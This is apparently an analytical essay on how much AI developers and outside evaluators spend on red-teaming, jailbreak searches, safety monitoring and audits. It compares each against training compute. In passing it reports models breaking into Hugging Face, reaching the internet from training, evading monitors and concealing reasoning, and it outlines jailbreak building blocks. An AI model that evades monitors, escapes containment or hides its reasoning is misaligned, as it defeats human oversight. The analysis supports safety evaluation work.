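| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Tests for misbehaviour, not resistance to attack |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI's training environment | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Tests the infrastructure, not a model |

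The table leaves out GPT-4, Llama 2, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose developers also described their red-teaming, and the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. No row covers all the testing a developer did on a model. No row gives totals for both testing and training in the same unit, so readers can't calculate the ratio of testing to training from any of them.

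### Hours of human testing

Developers' figures for human testing can't be compared from one model to the next. In its system card for o1, OpenAI reported that outside red-teamers had access to various versions of the models from early August to mid-September 2024. Those dates don't show how much testing they did, since a tester may have worked on the models every day or for only one afternoon.

The news article that gives the figure for ChatGPT agent does not make clear whether the 16 researchers had 40 hours each or 40 hours between them. If they had 40 hours each, they worked 640 hours in total, and the 1,000 hours reported for Fable 5 eleven months later would be a 56% increase. If they shared 40 hours, the increase would be 25-fold. Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so human testing grew either much more slowly than compute or much faster. The comparison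 is also limited because the two companies were testing different products for different dangers.

Longer testing doesn't guarantee that a model will resist jailbreaks. According to *Fable 5 Pwned*, the 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak. Less than 24 hours after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on social media to have broken through the safeguards. A jailbreak that works once is much weaker than a universal one, but a launch exposes a model to far more people than any red team includes.

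Developers still use people to test what a program can't, especially in biology. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic had reported a similar mix for Claude 4 Opus a year earlier, with an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons and red-teaming by experts from the consultancy Deloitte. The cost of such trials depends mostly on the number of participants, which doesn't need to rise with model size.

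### What 700,000 GPU-hours amounts to

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using "over 700,000 A100e GPU hours" to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. An A100e hour is the work that one Nvidia A100 chip does in an hour. OpenAI's figure is the most useful in the table because it can be converted into other units.

With the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, 10^23 FLOP take about 185,000 hours on an A100. The search would then come to

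700,000 / 185,000 × 10^23 ≈ 3.8×10^23 FLOP

That assumes the chips reached 50% of their peak speed. A jailbreak search mostly runs models instead of training them, and running models tends to use chips less fully. At the 5% to 20% that Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning, the total would be between 4×10^22 and 1.5×10^23 FLOP.

The same work would take about 212,000 hours on the newer H100, or a month on roughly 300 of them. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, it would cost about $320,000 to $640,000, almost exactly what Brundage and colleagues expect the cheapest kind of outside audit to cost. The 1,000 hours of human red-teaming reported for Fable 5 may have cost a similar amount, about $300,000 at $300 an hour. An expert costs far more per hour than a GPU, so comparing 700,000 GPU-hours with 1,000 human hours exaggerates the difference in spending.

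Without a figure for GPT-5.6's training compute, nobody can calculate what share of it the search represents. The search would equal at least 1% of training compute only if training took no more than 70 million A100-equivalent hours. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5's training was 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86 million chip-hours. If those chips were H100s, that equals about 285 million A100 hours, four times the limit. GPT-5.6's final training run may have been smaller than GPT-4.5's, as GPT-5's was.

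The 700,000 hours also exclude the work of experts and outside testers who attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI gives no total for that work in the same passage. The hours probably don't include training GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI built mainly for prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI called the amount of compute used to train GPT-Red unprecedented for safety work. If that training took as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a production model, the jailbreak search probably took far less.

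OpenAI also promised to keep running automated red-teaming for as long as GPT-5.6 was in use. A figure published at launch therefore covers only the testing done by then. The ratio of testing compute to training compute would keep rising after release even without further training, so two models' ratios would be comparable only at the same time since release.

### Red-teaming the training environment

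In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described another large automated exercise, this time directed at the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the barriers that keep models in training away from the internet and from one another. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT.

Converting tokens into FLOP requires the number of parameters, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, 300 billion tokens would take

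2 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^11) = 3×10^23 FLOP

That is about as much as the jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 under the Commission's assumptions. It would also be enough for 6,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, the higher limit in AISI's hacking tests. OpenAI gave some of the agents source code and technical documentation, so they probably accomplished more per token than an outside attacker would have.

The exercise followed several incidents, the latest on 20 September, when an internal research model gained limited access to the live internet. OpenAI published its account on 23 October, so the agents' work took less than five weeks.

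Tokens were probably not the main expense. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated. Its spending on R&D compute was projected at $9 billion for 2025, or about $25 million a day. Leaving even a tenth of that compute idle for one day would have cost at least four times the estimate for the whole jailbreak search. OpenAI may have moved the chips to other work, which would reduce the loss. But a testing budget that counts only compute and salaries leaves out the cost of delay, which can be what a developer most wants to avoid.

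It's unclear whether this exercise belongs in any model's testing budget, because the agents were looking for weaknesses in the infrastructure, and every model that trains there benefits from the repairs. OpenAI wouldn't automatically need to repeat the work for a model trained in the same environment with four times the compute. It would have more reason to if the next model were better at hacking, whatever its training compute.

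### Monitoring as a running cost

OpenAI's other prominent figure from 2026 is a 20% overhead for safety monitoring. It comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, after models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

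All this takes roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the compute that models use when they run, though the percentage varies a lot between workloads. It is not a percentage of training compute or of OpenAI's total compute.

If a developer monitors 10^24 FLOP of inference in a month, monitoring takes 2×10^23 FLOP. That amount doubles if use doubles, and falls to zero if nobody uses the model. By contrast, the developer decides how large a red-teaming budget is, can spend all of it before the model has any users, and can stop when the results level off.

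Red-teamers also do different work from monitors. They try to provoke failures that haven't happened yet, so that the developer can fix them or decide not to release the model. Monitoring only covers what a model is already doing, so it won't find a jailbreak that nobody has tried. A developer that counted monitoring as testing could report a budget that grew every month without having tried any new attacks.

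Monitoring overlaps with training compute in reinforcement learning, where the model produces large numbers of attempts at problems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining. If all of it had been monitored inference, a 20% monitoring overhead would have equaled 4% of pretraining compute. That is a substantial amount of compute for safety, and it grows with reinforcement learning without anyone having to set a ratio, but none of it goes to red-teaming.

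In September, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not bill customers for the system it announced in August. If that also applies to outside use, the cost reduces OpenAI's margins and grows with its sales, which gives the company a reason to make monitoring cheaper.

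Good monitoring could reduce the testing a model needs, since testers can tolerate more failures if monitors catch them quickly. But the monitors need testing too. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. People can also be slower than the monitors. In the September incident, the system detected the model's activity within 15 minutes, but DIGIT reported that the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection. More compute for monitoring would not have shortened that delay by much.

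### Tests shared between models

Developers often release several products based on one model, or several models at once, and test some of them together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect certain dangerous requests. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also shared a model, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

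This is a sensible way to save money, because two products with the same underlying model should have the same tendency to deceive, and testing both would mostly repeat the work. Only Fable has the classifiers, so Anthropic tested these safeguards separately with its own and outside red-teamers. When the classifiers detect a hacking request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The ratio of testing effort to training compute is hard to interpret when products share testing. If a developer puts effort T into testing a model with training compute C and releases it under two names, the ratio for each product could be T/C, if each is credited with all the testing, or T/(2C), if the testing is split evenly. In the first case, adding up the effort reported for each product would count the shared testing twice.

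GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI gave a single figure of 700,000 GPU-hours of search for the whole release. An equal split would leave Sol with only about 233,000, but if most of the hours went to Sol, the smaller models may have had very little search. OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to GPT-6 Astra's system card 19 days after publishing it. A week later, it added another on agents that run on Astra.

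Developers also reuse attacks. For Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Repeating old attacks takes very little compute, but it can make the newer model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks written by models whose task was to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse on it. To allow for this, OpenAI had attackers that it hadn't used in training write half of the set. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If those tests included attacks written to break earlier models, some of the difference would exist even if the two models were equally robust.

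The system card also reports a more informative measurement, in which an attacker can adapt over several turns of a conversation. A model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Readers can therefore see how robustness declines as the number of attempts rises, which a single success rate would not show. If other developers published results in this form, outsiders could compare models at the same number of attempts.

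The share of prompt injection attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, testers would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of at least one success, up from 18. Testers with four times the budget they had for the previous model would find fewer than a quarter as many failures using the same attacks.

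### Whether budgets have kept pace with training compute

OpenAI described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as "more intensive than for any earlier release". This description and the large automated exercises are fair evidence that its testing effort has grown. To show that testing effort has kept pace with training compute, a developer would have to publish testing totals in the same unit for at least two models, along with the training compute of both. The table contains no such pair for any developer, including OpenAI.

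Developers also choose which numbers to publish. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours of testing for GPT-5.6, but its two September announcements about Astra's safeguards describe the new red-teaming without giving figures. OpenAI also seems not to have updated the GPT-5.6 figure as testing continued. It published the figure in the card for the preview version, where it promised to keep testing, and repeated it in the card for the general release. The figure could be a conservative minimum, but it can't be used to measure how quickly testing grew.

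Some developers report what testing found rather than how much effort it took. OpenAI reported that the UK's AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, based on both manual and automated attacks. That count doesn't show how extensive the testing was, since a thorough search of a robust system and a brief look at a weak one could both produce it.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risks for Claude 4 Opus and rated the level of detail as high. It rated Google DeepMind's detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and found no such evaluations from DeepSeek for R1.

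Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked key results, such as details of red-teaming. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or that it might publish such results only once all its users have access. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

Google's later documents are more extensive, but it's still hard to tell who did the testing. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk, including hacking and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, complained that Google didn't name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, which could then at least have confirmed the basic facts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to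 the previous card for its evaluation approach. It notes that the safety results it lists come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red-teaming.

A longer card doesn't necessarily reveal more about testing effort. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card a light read that lacks much of what Anthropic includes, but OpenAI's is the one that reports GPU-hours, the only figure in the table that converts directly into compute. A standard form with hours, queries, GPU-hours and dates would make budgets easier to compare than another hundred pages of results would.

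The claim that testing has kept pace could also be true for an unimpressive reason. The final training run can shrink from one model to the next, as it did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If a developer increases its testing by half while its final run shrinks by a third, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.25:

1.5 / (2/3) = 2.25

The model may meanwhile have become much more capable, so the extra testing could still be too little. The same increase might look like a decline when measured against total R&D compute, which has grown quickly at OpenAI.

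OpenAI's published reasons for its testing suggest that its budget doesn't follow training compute. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and red-teamed its research environments during the pause, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra was approaching the company's highest danger threshold for hacking. It used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack its training environment after a model had reached the internet. In each case the company tested more because of what its models had done or seemed able to do. A budget set this way responds to evidence of danger, but part of the increase comes only after something has gone wrong.

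## What outside testers spend, and what it costs them to find failures

Outside testers sometimes publish the cost of their work in dollars or expert hours, which is easier to compare with a training budget than most of what developers disclose. Their largest known bill was for investigating an incident. Finding a jailbreak in a released model costs far less, under $60 by one estimate, and the cost depends mainly on how much the developer has invested in safeguards.

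### What METR's investigations cost

In August 2026, METR published what it called a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. It later published a proposal on how to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. According to a secondhand account of that proposal, which dates from October, the investigation took six days and used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for running models. A rigorous two-month investigation would have used more than $10 million.

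That is about $67,000 a day for the short investigation and over $160,000 a day for the long one, so METR presumably wanted to examine more at once as well as take longer. Models seem to have done part of the analysis, since Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, mentions that the investigators published their methods but not their prompts. Salaries would be extra, but even without them, $400,000 falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for their lowest level of audit, which would last several weeks to a few months.

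METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The API credits alone for one rigorous investigation would use up about 14% of that. METR also has to fund its studies of autonomous capabilities and monitoring systems, its risk assessments and its other incident investigations from the same money, so it couldn't investigate every incident this rigorously.

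A developer could more easily afford a $10 million investigation. By Denain and Wu's estimate, 1% of OpenAI's yearly R&D compute spending would be about $50 million, five times the cost of the investigation. But 1% of its spending on final training runs would be $4.8 million, less than half the cost. The cost also depends on how much the agents did and how many questions the investigators ask, so a small model that ran unsupervised for a month could cost more to investigate than a large one that misbehaved for an hour.

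Some valuable testing is much cheaper. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. At 40 hours a week and $300 an hour, the labour would come to $36,000 for the first and $72,000 for the second. These testers most needed permission to work inside the companies, which a larger budget would not have bought.

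METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes new work that assesses the risk from each company as a whole, rather than from single models, and combines the results into an assessment of the industry. If audit budgets are set as a percentage of training compute, it's not clear which training run to use for such an assessment.

### Expert time to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. In both cases, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract help with biological misuse. Finding one for the first model took ten minutes, because an already public attack worked on it. Finding one for the second took over seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

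At $300 an hour, the roughly 40-fold increase in effort raises the cost of one jailbreak from $50 (10 minutes) to about $2,100 (seven hours), which is still very little compared with an audit. These figures don't include the work behind what the expert had already learned from earlier attacks, though, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

A team with 40 hours could run 240 searches like the first but fewer than six like the second. A developer that improves its safeguards therefore needs a larger testing budget to learn as much about the remaining weaknesses. It can't assume there are none, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

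Growth in training compute is a poor explanation for the increase. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, compute would have doubled in six months. If effort followed a power law in compute, a 42-fold rise would need an exponent of about 5.4, and nobody proposes that testing budgets should grow that steeply. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, such as safety training, real-time monitoring and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

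Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says attackers have become more sophisticated every time defenders made progress. The time an expert needs therefore depends on the expert's methods as well as the model, and the same seven-hour search might take less time a year later.

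### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Its testers assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false authority and encoded text, most of them adapted from public sources. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. The table shows the results from *AI Security Leaderboard* and the accompanying announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

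| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For hacking requests alone, an attacker could expect to spend $24 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. This figure measures how hard the search is with FAR.AI's tools, and nobody has offered to sell a jailbreak at that price.

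For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks that experts composed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An expert would therefore need one or two attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, while a random search would need about 16. But the experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random search had exposed, so a cheap random search can apparently show where a model is weak, even if it greatly understates how weak.

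The two models that resisted the attacks may still have undiscovered weaknesses. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which worked best in OpenAI's comparison of attackers. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks suggests that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would work. The testers could draw on more than 100 million combinations, so that limit still allows for 300,000 working ones.

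Newer versions weren't consistently safer, and the developer predicted the results better than the model's generation did. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other areas, and random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks, had also withstood them.

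### Why compute alone predicts so little

The $14,000 figure is about 240 times the $58 one. If the effort needed to break a model grew in proportion to its training compute, the strongest of the four would have to have used at least 240 times the compute of the weakest. If effort grew with the square root of compute, as the cost of running a fixed test does, the ratio would have to be about 58,000. The developers haven't published comparable compute figures, but differences that large between rival flagship models are very hard to believe.

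Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's training compute was the same in both cases, but the effort differed 30-fold because the developer had concentrated its defences on biological misuse. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A budget based on training compute can't account for either difference.

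The UK AI Security Institute also compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better on average, but Davies notes that the improvement was far smaller than the 40-fold change between the two models tested six months apart. The comparison didn't use compute, but because compute is only a rough guide to capability, it would probably not have predicted robustness much better.

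Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break, but their attackers were language models that the strongest targets could match. The skilled people in the competition may still have been so far ahead of the target models that differences between models hardly mattered. If models overtake human red-teamers, capability could become a better predictor of how hard a model is to break.

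Greater capability can make a system easier to break. The institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. A developer who upgrades the model but not the monitor creates a weakness that the previous version didn't have. Testing the new combination would matter even if the training compute had barely changed.

These results don't show that large models need little testing. It took only ten minutes to prove that one model's safeguards had failed, but its developer would then have to repair them and test again, probably many times. The time to the first jailbreak therefore underestimates the total work, especially for the models that are jailbroken fastest, because they need the most repair.

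### Less time and limited access

Testers can only spend a budget if they have enough time with the model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that developers were giving some outside testers days rather than weeks to test a model before its release. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage limit before finishing a thorough evaluation.

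Suppose a developer allows one million tokens a minute, shared equally by four groups of testers, for five days. Each group gets

10^6 × 1,440 × 5 / 4 = 1.8 billion tokens

At 50 million tokens per run, the group's access time and token limit allow 36 runs. If each run cost $10, as in AISI's hacking tests, the group would spend $360, and a $1 million grant would not buy it any more runs. Three weeks of access would allow about 150. In this example, a rule that quadrupled the testing budget would not allow more runs unless it also quadrupled the time or the token limit.

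Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short testing windows and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan added that models now cheat more and detect tests more often, which makes each extra hour of testing less informative.

The pre-release window may matter less than it used to. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm then or in the developer's own tests. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal safety testing, supports his argument. Testing throughout training would require giving outsiders longer access, including to models that their developers may never release.

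Outside testers are short of time partly because they are short of people. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol 17 days later. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking the length of task that models can complete, METR warns that limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or skip them. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, with trouble building benchmarks quickly enough and running all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

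### Why stronger models need costlier tests

METR quickly tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. A test can set such a bound only if the model fails consistently at some level of difficulty. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR couldn't establish a bound. To do so, METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use.

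METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. It wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information. A larger budget could help with the time and evaluations, but not with the information.

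Hard tasks take a lot of work to prepare. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its methods, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. To get a human baseline for a task's length, testers pay skilled people to complete it. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics in 2024 were shocked that one set of science questions had cost $100,000 to make. The post argues that benchmarks get more expensive as models improve, even before counting the work of writing the tasks.

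The cost of human baselines for n tasks is roughly

n × b × L × w

where b is the number of people who attempt each task, L is the task's length in hours and w is the hourly wage. If two people attempt each of 31 eight-hour tasks at $100 an hour, the baselines cost about $50,000. If each task takes a working month of 160 hours, they cost about $1 million.

If testers keep everything else constant, the cost of baselines grows as fast as the length of task that models can complete. METR gives a doubling time of seven months for its original measurements, which would make baselines 3.3 times as expensive each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months, which would make them eight times as expensive. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the cost would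 grow slightly more slowly than compute at the first rate and by twice the yearly multiple at the second. This is one of the better arguments for a budget that keeps pace with compute, though the cost rises because of the models' growing ability rather than compute itself.

Testers can avoid some of this expense by estimating how long a task would take people instead of paying them to complete it. The November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in its original collection. Such estimates are less reliable than measured times, particularly for work that nobody has yet done.

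The update also added tasks that require judgement, which computers can't grade automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. People therefore still have to write the hard tests and grade many of the answers. Automation has not yet taken over this work, though Brundage and colleagues expected it to make audits cheaper.

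Realistic hacking tests can require testers to buy information about unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, based on serious flaws of this kind. His team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once someone published it.

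### Who pays for independence

Donors fund most of METR's work, and a contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" that developers provide for evaluations, research and engineering.

METR would need a large part of its funding to pay for a $10 million investigation itself. If the developer under investigation supplied the tokens instead, it could limit the investigation by supplying fewer. A compute levy or a mandatory audit could take that decision away from the developer, provided the law also secured access.

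Outside testers with sensitive access also have to pay for their own security, because a tester that keeps confidential material about several rival developers is an attractive target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

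Embedding evaluators in a company removes some of the obstacles that testers described to Axios, because the evaluators don't have to start again with each release or fit all their work into a few days. Six people working full time would put in roughly 11,000 hours a year, about ten times the hours of red-teaming reported for Fable 5. But they have to examine a whole company, including its training processes and how it handles incidents.

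Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote the essay before the six employees started. He cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

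The objection about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. More money would help METR with staffing and might let it move to separate offices, but would not give it legal powers. As for the objection about social ties, few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and excluding everyone with friends at the leading companies would leave even fewer.

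OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. METR works with both companies, so its staff shortage affects both.

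Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, suggests that evaluators can partly address doubts about their independence by publishing the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists can then judge whether an investigation was competent or too friendly. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. On this view, outside testers should spend more of their time producing new evidence, which is open-ended work with no obvious budget.

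Redactions can defeat this plan. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, however many hours the evaluators spent on it.
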